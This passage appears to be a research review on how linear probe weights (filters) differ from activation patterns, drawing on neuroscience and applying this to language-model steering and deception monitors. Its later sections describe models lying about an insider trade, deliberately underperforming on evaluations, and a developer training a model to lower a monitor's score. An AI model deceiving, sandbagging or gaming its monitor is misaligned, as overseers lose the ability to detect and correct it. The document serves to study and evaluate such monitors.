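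Channels without signal ranked above channels with signal only when the signal was weak, and even then they rarely reached the top ten. For one classifier, a support vector machine, the average cosine similarity between the size of each channel's weights and the true signal was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concluded that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, but that it is hard to tell whether they do in a given dataset. They also noted that they had not varied the correlation of noise between channels, which determines how far a filter differs from its pattern.

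The choice of classifier probably explains part of their result. Strengthening the signal multiplies the difference of means by a constant, which leaves the direction of the Fisher discriminant R⁻¹δ unchanged, so its weights would be equally misleading for strong and weak signals. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. When the groups are far apart compared with their scatter, that boundary is almost perpendicular to the difference of means, and the weights resemble the pattern. The fitting method and the separation between classes, as well as the background, can therefore affect whether a probe's weights are misleading.

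### Correlated noise between neurons

A neuron's firing varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus is the same, and neurons share some of this variation, in what are called noise correlations. Averbeck, Latham and Pouget's *Neural correlations, population coding and computation* reviews the search for general principles that relate these correlations to the amount of information in a population of neurons.

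Two neurons are enough to show how an untuned neuron, one whose average firing does not depend on the stimulus, can be useful. Suppose only neuron 1 is tuned, and its average response changes by δ between two stimuli. Both neurons have noise variance σ², and the correlation between their noise is ρ. The best weights are then proportional to (1, −ρ), and the squared signal-to-noise ratio is

δ² / (σ²(1 − ρ²))

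With ρ = 0.5, the untuned neuron raises this ratio by a third. With ρ = 0.1, the gain is only 1%, but it grows with the number of untuned neurons. With 100 untuned neurons and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair in the population, the gain would be about 10%, because averaging many untuned neurons gives a cleaner measurement of the noise they share with neuron 1.

Correlation can also reduce information. If both neurons are tuned and respond in the same way, the squared ratio is 2δ²/(σ²(1 + ρ)), which falls as ρ rises. If one neuron's response increases by δ while the other's decreases by δ, the denominator becomes σ²(1 − ρ), so the ratio rises with ρ. The effect of correlation depends on how the direction of the shared noise compares with the direction of the signal.

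*Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex* shows how much the weights matter when decoding activity from the part of a rat's brain that processes touch from the whiskers. The researchers removed the noise correlations by shuffling the order of trials separately for each neuron. This improved performance by 44% on average when they decoded by simply pooling the responses, which ignores the correlations, but it made no systematic difference when they used optimal weights.

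In human recordings, the firing of untuned neurons can be correlated with that of tuned ones. *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons* describes neurons that fire differently for different categories of picture and neurons whose firing follows the interaction of slow and fast brain rhythms. While people held a picture in memory, the firing of the two kinds of neuron tended to rise and fall together, in 162 pairs from the hippocampus and 892 from the amygdala. The correlation was stronger than in shuffled trials, even for pairs in which the rhythm-following neuron did not distinguish the categories.

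The difference between filters and patterns also matters for studying how an animal's brain uses its neurons' activity to make decisions. A neuron's choice probability measures how well its activity predicts the animal's decision when the stimulus favors neither choice. In the standard model, the decision depends on a weighted sum w·x of the neurons' activity. Each neuron's covariance with that sum is an entry of Cw, where C is the neurons' covariance matrix. Haufe and colleagues' transformation uses the same product, so choice probabilities reflect the pattern of the decision, while w is its filter. Haefner and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived the exact relationship between choice probabilities and weights and used it to show how researchers could infer the weights.

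It is therefore also a mistake to read a pattern as a filter. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* points out that neurons that play no part in a decision can have clear choice probabilities just because their noise is correlated with that of neurons that do. Silencing such a neuron might leave the decision unchanged. An investigator who wants to repair a language model faces the same risk, because part of the activation can change whenever the model deceives even if later layers don't use that part.

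### What each kind of model implies about causes

Weichwald and colleagues worked out what a researcher can infer about causes from two tests of each measurement. The encoding test is whether the measurement, considered alone, varies with the experimental condition. The decoding test is whether it still helps to identify the condition when all the other measurements are available. The causal conclusions depend on whether the condition is a stimulus before the brain activity or a response after it.

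| Varies with the condition alone | Helps given the other measurements | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

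Weichwald and colleagues argue that measurements that provide context, such as the heartbeat channel, are informative, though other neuroscientists had called them confounds. If a measurement helps only in combination with others, it must influence one of them or share a cause with it. The decoding test alone can also miss real effects. If a stimulus changes region 1, which then changes region 2, region 2 may add nothing once region 1 is known, even though the stimulus affects both.

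They used both tests on EEG from 18 men who had received a signal either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms over the movement or visual areas passed both tests, and the evidence suggested that the signal affected at least some of them directly, meaning only that no other measured feature lay in between. Rhythms in higher areas varied with the signal but added nothing to the decoding, so they were probably responses to other brain activity.

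These rules assume that the tests detect every kind of dependence. Linear methods such as the transformation detect only correlation, and uncorrelated measurements can still be dependent unless all the variables jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution.

Under the rules, what a difference in activations reveals about deception depends on how the labels arise. If an experimenter decides at random which conversations include an instruction to lie, the instruction comes before the activations, and any reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the instruction, possibly including its wording. If the experimenter instead lets the model answer freely and sorts the answers into lies and truths afterward, the label comes after the activations. The difference of means then contains only possible causes of lying, mixed with other things that tend to accompany those causes.

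### The decoder's dictum

Researchers can avoid interpreting weights by asking only whether decoding succeeds. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, write that the usual aim of decoding in neuroscience is to infer whether the information is present. A common method, the searchlight, trains a separate decoder on each small region of the brain and maps the accuracies. Haufe and colleagues accept such maps as evidence that a region contains information about the condition.

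Many neuroscientists conclude that a brain region represents whatever they can decode from it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. They hold that a brain state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the rest of the brain uses that information. A linear decoder will use any difference between the experimental conditions, whether or not the brain does.

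Their main example is the primary visual cortex, where neuroscientists understand fairly well how neurons encode the orientation of lines. Decoders can identify the orientation from brain scans of this area, even though the scans are too coarse to resolve the columns of neurons that encode it. The decoders might rely on slight irregularities in how each measured volume samples the columns, on a large-scale bias in the area's map of the visual field, or on activity caused by the edges of the image. Decoding motion also works better in the primary visual cortex than in area MT, even though most neurons in MT encode the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

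Computing the pattern would not solve this problem. If a decoder relied on the edges of the image, its pattern would accurately map the activity caused by edges, but a researcher could still mistake it for a map of orientation. Computing the pattern removes the background, but researchers still have to determine what the remaining signal represents.

Testing the decoder on new kinds of examples helps more. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes a decoder trained to distinguish one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It should work even on signals from the retina, because any two different pictures produce different responses there. If it also worked on pictures of new cats and dogs, that would show that the two categories are separable to some extent, but the decoder might still depend on a single feature, such as ear shape. A researcher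 could check this by testing the decoder on artificial pictures with only some of the features. The equivalent for a deception probe would be to test it on lies about new topics, then on honest text that shares particular features with lies.

### Training brain activity on a decoder's score

In neurofeedback, a person in a brain scanner watches a display that changes with a decoder's score and tries to raise the score. Researchers use this method to produce a chosen brain state and observe its effects on behavior. The method assumes that raising the score produces the state.

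In *Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning*, Oblak, Lewis-Peacock and Sulzer (2017) examined the assumption in a simulated visual cortex. They trained a decoder to distinguish gratings at three orientations, then rewarded the simulated cortex for activity that raised the decoder's score for one of them. The cortex began with random activity and reinforced whatever had just raised the score. After 1,000 simulated runs, the learned activity had an average correlation of 0.44 with the decoder's weights for the target orientation, but only 0.15 with the activity a real grating would have produced.

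The learning rule helps explain this. At each step, the simulated brain multiplies its current activity x by the change in the score and adds the result to what it has learned. If the score is roughly w·x, the average addition is proportional to Cw, where C is the covariance of the spontaneous activity. When the spontaneous activity is independent noise of equal strength everywhere, Cw points in the same direction as the filter w, so the brain learns the filter.

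When Oblak and colleagues made random orientation signals half of the spontaneous activity, the correlation with the true pattern rose to 0.63 and the correlation with the weights fell to 0.35, reversing the earlier result. C now contained the orientation patterns, so multiplying by it moved the learned activity toward them, much as Haufe and colleagues' transformation does. Real spontaneous activity in the visual cortex contains such signals, so the reversed result is more realistic. Oblak and colleagues also attribute part of the original mismatch to their decoder, which gave no weight to many of the locations that respond to the grating.

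A developer who trains a language model to lower its monitor's score could have the same problem. For a linear probe, the score falls fastest when the activation moves opposite to the weight vector. With the filter (1, 2) from the two-channel example, a small step in that direction lowers the score in proportion to 1² + 2² = 5, and four-fifths of the reduction comes from channel 2, which has nothing to do with the state.

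## Filters and patterns inside language models

The distinction between filters and patterns matters for a deception monitor only if the background in a language model's activations is correlated or uneven. One can test this by comparing two detectors on new examples, one that uses the difference of means and one that uses a covariance-adjusted direction.

Sadeghi and Becker made this comparison. They also added each direction to the activations to see which one changed the model's behavior most.

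### A family of directions

Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker examined everything in between, using the family

w = (R + μI)⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference of means, R is the background covariance within the two classes, and μ is the diagonal loading, which moves the direction toward δ as it grows. They scaled every direction to the same length.

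They measured μ in units of τ, the average background variance per entry, because activations differ in scale between models: τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA but several thousand in Gemma. They tried 13 loadings, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, and then δ itself.

An activation has several thousand entries, and Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than that, so R had no inverse. The low-μ end of this family is therefore not quite the Fisher discriminant. As μ approaches zero, w becomes the part of δ that lies in directions where the training examples within each class do not vary. That lack of variation is an accident of the sample, so a useful detector needs some loading.

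Sadeghi and Becker took activations from LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B at the last token of each text, in a layer a little before the middle. The texts for truthfulness were TruthfulQA questions, each followed by a true or false answer, and the texts for sentiment were positive and negative Yelp reviews. They estimated the directions on half of the questions or reviews and tested them on the rest.

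They measured steering toward truthfulness by how much it raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the change in the log-odds of positive words against negative ones.

A hard enough push in almost any direction will change what a model does, so a fair comparison has to control for general disruption. Sadeghi and Becker defined the side effect of a push as

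K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

over 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's predictions for the next token without and with the push, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. They compared all directions at the same small value of K. This equalizes the disruption on neutral text, though not necessarily on the questions and reviews.

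### Detection and steering peak in different places

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near μ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.97 puts their averages 2.7 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.60 puts them 0.36 apart. The first half of Premise 3 therefore holds for these two concepts. The background is far from uncorrelated and equal, and a monitor that used the difference of means as its weights would be much less accurate.

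Steering worked best with far more loading, between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. No direction steered clearly better than the difference of means. The largest improvement was 9.6%, in Qwen, below the 10% that Sadeghi and Becker had required in advance.

Sentiment looked like an exception, but Sadeghi and Becker measured the difference of means in one context and used it to steer in another. The best probes steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better. However, the difference of means described activations after up to 120 words of a review. The steering prompt contained 24 words and the unfinished sentence about the experience, which left the model about to give a verdict.

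When they repeated the experiment with matching texts for the two tasks, the advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. In the table, the loadings are multiples of τ from the matched experiment. The last two columns show the steering effect at τ as a share of the effect of the difference of means.

| Concept | Model | Best loading for detection | Best loading for steering | Effect at τ, original texts | Effect at τ, matched texts |
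|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 1–3 | 100–316 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 1–3 | 100 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3–1 | 3–10 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 32 | 100–316 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3–10 | 32–316 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 3 | 10 to difference of means | 100% | 54% |

Gemma's 130% suggests that the difference of means does not always steer better than the probe. Matching the texts required removing an instruction from the prompt, which cut the effect of Gemma's difference of means by two-thirds. The effect of the direction at τ also fell, but by less. Steering still peaked at a higher loading than detection.

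The order of the two peaks is the more reliable result. When Sadeghi and Becker tried ten layers in each model, the order held in 59 of 60 combinations, all but one early layer of LLaMA. When they rotated the activations instead of adding a vector, it also held in the four cases where rotation produced a large enough side effect to compare.

It is less clear how closely real monitors match the low end of this family. When there are fewer examples than entries and a logistic probe can separate the classes perfectly, weakening its penalty moves it toward the boundary with the widest gap, which may be a different direction. These experiments also did not test deception. The models read answers that people had written and labeled, and they had no reason to mislead anyone. Recognizing a false answer is not lying, and a model's activations when it lies could have a different pattern and a different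 background.

### Why a good probe steers weakly

Sadeghi and Becker tried a simple explanation, which is that behavior responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means. In that case,

effect of w / effect of δ ≈ (strength of w / strength of δ) × cos(w, δ)

where each strength is the one that produces the permitted side effect. At the probe end of the family, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the side-effect limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for δ. A cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong would give 42% of the effect.

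The predicted curves had roughly the right shape in all six cases, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured curves, but the prediction for Gemma was too low throughout. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's difference of means that helps neither to detect the concept nor to steer the model. A difference of means can therefore include much that has little to do with the behavior of interest, and investigators who use one to describe deception should expect this.

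The two kinds of direction also behave differently when one carries them from model A to model B. Suppose a matrix M converts A's activations into estimates of B's, and a matrix N converts B's into estimates of A's. A steering vector v is a change in A's activations, so it becomes Mv. A probe's weights w have to score B's activations, and one can do this by converting them first:

w·(Nx) = (Nᵀw)·x

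The new weights are therefore Nᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker fitted these matrices on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes, while the transferred differences of means had 44–93% of the steering effect. The probe kept more in 11 of 12 cases, but this is weak evidence because nine of the 12 were inconclusive under criteria fixed in advance. The matrices also fitted the test texts less well than neutral text, which could account for part of the lost steering.

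### Detecting first, then steering

A developer can use a filter to decide when to intervene and a pattern to decide how. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with factual questions that the models could answer with "I don't know". They grouped the questions by whether any of a model's six answers was correct, then used the difference between the two groups' mean activations to steer the model toward abstaining.

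Without a filter, steering made the models abstain more often on questions where their wrong answers had been inconsistent. The increase was 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, but only 5, 4 and 2 points on questions where they had consistently repeated a wrong answer. Steering also made the models abstain on some questions that they had answered correctly.

Sadeghi and Becker then steered the models only on questions that a probe flagged. For the same loss of correct answers, this increased abstention on inconsistent errors by 29 points instead of 25 in LLaMA, 25 instead of 12 in Qwen, and 17 instead of 15 in Gemma. Only Qwen passed their stricter test, which required keeping 80% of the benefit of unfiltered steering while losing no more than half as many correct answers.

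The filter and the pattern were less distinct for this third concept. Steering along the probe's own direction produced about as many abstentions as steering along the difference of means in Qwen and Gemma, and clearly fewer only in LLaMA. So we can infer little about the size of the gap for deception from its size for truthfulness.

### Specifying what a model should ignore

Patterns are useful for training as well as steering. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, train models not to rely on a chosen concept. For example, a model that screens résumés may recognize an applicant's gender but should not use it. The training penalty needs a direction to represent the concept.

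They show why this should be the pattern. Suppose the model's output is u·x, where x is the activation and u is a set of output weights. If the concept changes by one unit, x moves by the pattern a, so the output changes by u·a. The output stays the same only if u·a = 0.

Making u perpendicular to the filter does not ensure this. In the two-channel EEG example, the pattern was (1, 0) and the filter was (1, 2). Output weights of (2, −1) are perpendicular to the filter, but the output still changes by 2 for every unit of signal.

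Fel and colleagues tested the choice of direction on pictures of birds. In the training pictures, every land bird appeared on a land background and every water bird on a water background, so a classifier could label every training picture correctly from the background alone. They penalized the classifier for relying on the background, then measured its accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background.

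They estimated the background's direction by placing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. With the classifier trained on top of a fixed image model, penalizing the difference of means gave about 90% accuracy on the hardest combination, while penalizing the direction of a logistic probe fitted to the same balanced pictures gave about 80%.

This is good evidence that the best detector can be a poor choice for specifying a concept. But it comes from an image model, and the paired pictures made the pattern unusually easy to estimate. It would be much harder to write honest and deceptive transcripts that differ only in the deception.

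### From the probe to the principal component

Fel and colleagues also give an account of what the difference of means optimizes. For a direction v of length 1, let G be the difference between the two groups' average scores, V the variance of the scores over all examples, and r their correlation with the label. If the groups are equally large, then

G² = 4r²V

A least-squares probe uses the v that maximizes r², regardless of the variance. The difference of means maximizes G², which is equivalent to maximizing r²V.

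In the EEG example, scores along the filter are more accurate than scores along the pattern, with a squared correlation with the label of 0.84 compared with 0.69. But the pattern accounts for much more of the variation in the recordings. The variance of the scores is 3.27 along the pattern and 0.53 along the filter.

One can put more or less weight on variance by maximizing

r²V^γ

At γ = 0 this gives the Fisher discriminant, and at γ = 1 the difference of means. As γ grows, the direction approaches the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most regardless of the label. Statisticians call this family continuum regression. Diagonal loading also moves the direction from the filter to the difference of means, but it does not continue toward the first principal component.

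In the bird experiment, the Fisher end did worst, with about 61% accuracy for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, leveled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. Fel and colleagues suggest that a penalty along a low-variance direction does not stop the classifier from using the high-variance directions that also carry the background. When γ is too high, the penalty restricts variation unrelated to the background. The nonlinear classifier did slightly better at γ = 1.5 than at the difference of means, so the difference of means is one good choice among several.

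### Encoders and decoders in sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also look for directions without labeling any examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

The number fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its decoder direction. In a simple version, the encoder calculates the strength from the activation as

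fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant.

The first equation is a forward model with many latent states, so the decoder direction dᵢ is a pattern. The encoder weights eᵢ estimate a latent state from the activation, so they are a filter, apart from the cutoff at zero.

Suppose a dictionary has only two features, with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If they are present with strengths f₁ and f₂, the activation is (f₁ + 0.6f₂, 0.8f₂). The encoder can recover f₁ by subtracting 0.75 times the second entry from the first. Its weights for the first feature are therefore (1, −0.75), even though that feature has no effect on the second entry.

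Fel and colleagues note that the encoder and decoder directions match only when the dictionary's directions are all perpendicular. When two features often occur together, the encoder weights for one can turn away from the other while its decoder direction stays the same. They recommend the encoder for detecting a concept and the decoder for specifying it.

A decoder direction is still only the pattern of a feature the autoencoder has learned, which may not be the feature an investigator wants. *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) looked for the feature of a small Gemma model that best distinguished each of 27 word-level concepts, and found the same feature for five of them. An investigator could easily give such a feature too specific a name.

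### Detecting, steering and silencing

Researchers can use a direction to detect or steer a behavior, and they can also remove the direction from the activations. If the model then stops showing the behavior, this suggests that it was using something along that direction. Steering can't establish this, because strong steering may produce the behavior in a way the model normally wouldn't.

The EEG example shows how a direction can be excellent for detection but poor for silencing. Removing everything along the pattern (1, 0) leaves only channel 2, which contains no signal. Removing everything along the filter (1, 2) leaves a difference of (2.4, −1.2) between the two conditions, nearly as long as the original (3, 0). After the filter direction is removed, the old detector gives the same score every time, but a new one would have an error rate of only about 10%. A developer who saw that the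 old score had stopped varying could wrongly conclude that the state was gone.

The best way to remove a state uses both the filter and the pattern. Fel and colleagues explain that an erasure method called LEACE uses the filter to estimate the amount of the concept, then subtracts that amount of the pattern. In the EEG example, the filter's estimate is x₁ + 2x₂. Subtracting it from channel 1 leaves −2x₂, the best guess of what channel 1 would have contained without the signal. Deleting channel 1 would also remove the signal, but it would destroy the background there.

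If the difference of means mostly reflects the topics of the deceptive examples, silencing it could leave the deception intact. Later layers may also rebuild what an intervention removes. When Fel and colleagues trained an image model with LEACE applied at one layer, linear probes could barely detect the background at that layer but could detect it well again within two layers. If silencing fails, the model may still have been using the state, so a developer would need to check the later layers.

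### Concepts in quiet directions

A filter differs most from the pattern when the pattern lies along directions with high background variance. In related work, Acharya and colleagues studied the unembedding matrices of 17 language models, which turn a model's final activation into a score for each possible next token. They ranked directions by how much the tokens' entries in the matrix vary along them.

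Differences of means for word-level concepts, such as male versus female or present versus past tense, lay disproportionately in the low-variance directions. Ranked from highest variance to lowest, the directions needed to capture half of a concept vector's squared length accounted for 93% of the variance on average, compared with 76% for a random vector. This gap was close to zero in two small Llama models and reversed in one other model.

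Acharya and colleagues suggest that the high-variance directions encode grammatical information. In six of eight models, those directions were better for identifying a word's part of speech. In three of the five models tested for steering, steering along the high-variance part of a concept disrupted predictions more than steering along the low-variance part. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 383%, compared with 223% for the low-variance part.

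Activations and the unembedding matrix need not have low variance in the same directions. If they did, patterns would already lie mostly in directions with little background variance, and filters would need to differ less from them. The cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments suggest that filters still point in quite different directions from patterns. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to more abstract concepts such as honesty.

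### What steering success depends on

So far, steering has mostly worked better with the pattern than with the filter. But the effect of steering also depends on how later layers process the change in activations, which neither the pattern nor the filter captures.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, make this precise. Let v be a small push, J the matrix that converts it into changes in the scores of the possible next tokens, and r a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the others. The change in the total probability of those tokens is approximately

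σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(Jv, r)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is large if the push has a large effect on the model's predictions of any kind. The second, responsiveness, is small if the concept's tokens are very unlikely in this context or already almost certain. The third, alignment, shows whether the push favors those tokens over others.

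Across four models and 50 concepts, differences of means had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes, which fits the pattern's advantage in steering. But only a few dozen directions, around 1% of the total, had much capacity, and which ones did depended on the context. Alignment also changed with the context, so the same push could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another.

A vector that fails to steer may therefore still accurately describe how the activations differ. Perhaps the later layers do not use that difference in this context, or perhaps the relevant words were too unlikely for a small push to matter. A vector can also steer strongly without being an accurate description, because it happens to lie along a sensitive direction. Investigators should treat steering as one of several tests of a description.

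### Using one vector for both

Some researchers doubt that developers need two directions. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a nonlinear detector at each layer of a language model and use vectors extracted from it for both detection and steering. They report steering models toward concepts such as Shakespearean English, particular programming languages and dishonesty, including some that earlier methods could not steer.

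To get the vectors, the method calculates the gradient g of the detector's output at each training example, which is the direction in which the output rises fastest. It then averages the matrices ggᵀ and takes the leading eigenvectors, the directions to which the detector is most sensitive. If the detector were linear, g would equal its weights w at every example, and the method would return the filter. The method therefore challenges the claim that acting on a model requires a pattern.

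On one hallucination-detection test using LLaMA-3.1-8B, the detectors reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o as a judge. The nonlinear method contributed little on that test, since logistic probes combined across layers reached 93.5%. It helped more when Beaglehole and colleagues transferred the directions to a broader kind of hallucination.

The steering results are easier to reconcile with the rest of the evidence than they may seem. The component of a filter w = R⁻¹δ along the difference of means is proportional to

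w·δ = δᵀR⁻¹δ

which is always positive. A push along the filter therefore always moves the activations partly in the direction of the pattern, and a stronger push can make up for a small cosine. Beaglehole and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept and model. Their examples show that a detector's vector can steer, but Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at a fixed side effect is the better guide to which vector steers most efficiently.

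AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares methods on detection and intervention. Sadeghi and Becker summarize its results as showing that a trained probe and the difference of means can detect equally well but differ when used to intervene. In their own tests, they found a wide gap in detection. One difference is that AxBench scores every token and keeps the highest score, whereas they scored only the last token. When they applied AxBench's scoring rule to their own directions, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. However, they had fitted those directions to last tokens, so this doesn't show that the rule is worse for probes fitted to every token. Shafran and Geva later took their formulas for both kinds of direction from AxBench, along with its method of judging fluency.

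A compromise may weaken detection only slightly. Shafran and Geva trained probes using only the high-capacity directions, and these steered 17–118% better than ordinary probes but were only 3% worse at detection. Sadeghi and Becker found similar results for truthfulness in LLaMA. Raising the loading from τ to 10τ increased the steering effect from 21% to 74% of the effect achieved with the difference of means, and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

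Even that small loss could matter for a deception monitor that must run at a very low false positive rate, and a developer can avoid it by storing a second vector. Beaglehole and colleagues' own system is only partly a single-vector design. After projecting the activations onto the shared vectors, it trains another predictor to combine the results across layers, and only the detector uses that predictor.

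## What deception monitors have been shown to detect

Researchers have built monitors that accurately separate deceptive from honest transcripts. But this accuracy only shows that the monitors can predict the labels, so what they detect depends on what the labels represent.

### Deception and its look-alikes

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Under this definition, true but misleading statements can be deceptive, and not all false statements are.

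One scale for classifying deception is adapted from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its appearance, and an opossum plays dead by reflex when it feels threatened. Only a poker player, who bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, deceives strategically. The table lists cases that resemble strategic deception and, for each kind of case, what a "deceptive" label often marks in the data.

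| Case | How it differs from strategic deception | What the label often marks |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model believes its false statement | A mismatch with an answer key |
| Trained reflex | A cue triggers the falsehood, with no aim to mislead | The presence of the cue |
| Changed belief | The prompt has altered what the model takes to be true | A mismatch with the model's answer to a neutral prompt |
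| Role-play | The model may treat its words as fiction | A conflict between a character's words and the scenario |
| Instructed lying | The prompt asks for the falsehood | The instruction in the prompt |
| Text about deception | The model describes deceit without deceiving | The topic, if only the deceptive examples mention deceit |

Role-play is common in deception data because it is an easy way to make a model say false things. In one example from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance but also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. MASK would count the answer as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

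A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case its claim was not a lie.

Hollinsworth and colleagues target "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. A true statement counts if the model wrongly believes it is false. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may contain clear evidence of the belief, the model may state it reliably once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model may have needed to learn it to do well in training.

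### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Much of the later work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, each training pair contains the same simple statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers supply the statement themselves and leave out its last five tokens, so the text might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the model's activations can reflect whether the claim is true. A logistic probe then learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement.

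Each training example is labeled by its instruction, and the model tells no lies in any of them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives the settings for a reproduction with Llama 3.3 70B. The probe uses activations from layer 22 and is trained with a penalty on large weights. Its threshold is set using 1,000 replies to ordinary requests.

The probe was tested on scenarios quite unlike its training data. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 on datasets like these. This is good evidence that the activations have something in common when a model is told to be deceptive and when it conceals a trade.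 However, Smith and colleagues point out that the trading test is itself a role-play with an elaborate persona.

The reported recall was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless responses, even though the probe's score for a response is an average over tokens. When they set the threshold from each response's average score, recall on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of harmless responses. The correction does not change the AUROC.

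Natarajan and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless fiction. They cite earlier work suggesting that such probes may distinguish factual answers from creative writing, which would explain those false alarms. In another example, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to play down problems. When asked whether the company knew about software faults before two crashes, the model told the truth, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Perhaps the probe was detecting a departure from what the role called for.

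The same explanation could account for the probe's AUROC of 0.374 on one part of MASK, which means it usually ranked honest answers above deceptive ones. Reversing the probe's sign would have given 0.626, so it was detecting something related to the labels.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

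Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. A simpler explanation is that both halves of a pair contain the same statement, so its content largely cancels out of the difference between them and only the instruction remains. The result shows that the contrast matters a great deal, but a probe that detected the wording of the instruction would produce it too.

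They then wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. Across ten test datasets, the original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The single pair that did best on validation data gave 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797. This last figure is inflated because they chose each pair using its results on the same data. The best pair on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

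They also generated a test set for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only eight. This suggests that the kinds of deception overlap but are not interchangeable.

### Many directions for one label

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, examined how many directions in a model's activations distinguish responses labeled deceptive from other responses. They gave models multiple-choice questions, told them to argue for either a correct or an incorrect answer, and labeled the arguments for incorrect answers "deceptive". They acknowledge that arguments written on request may not capture true deception.

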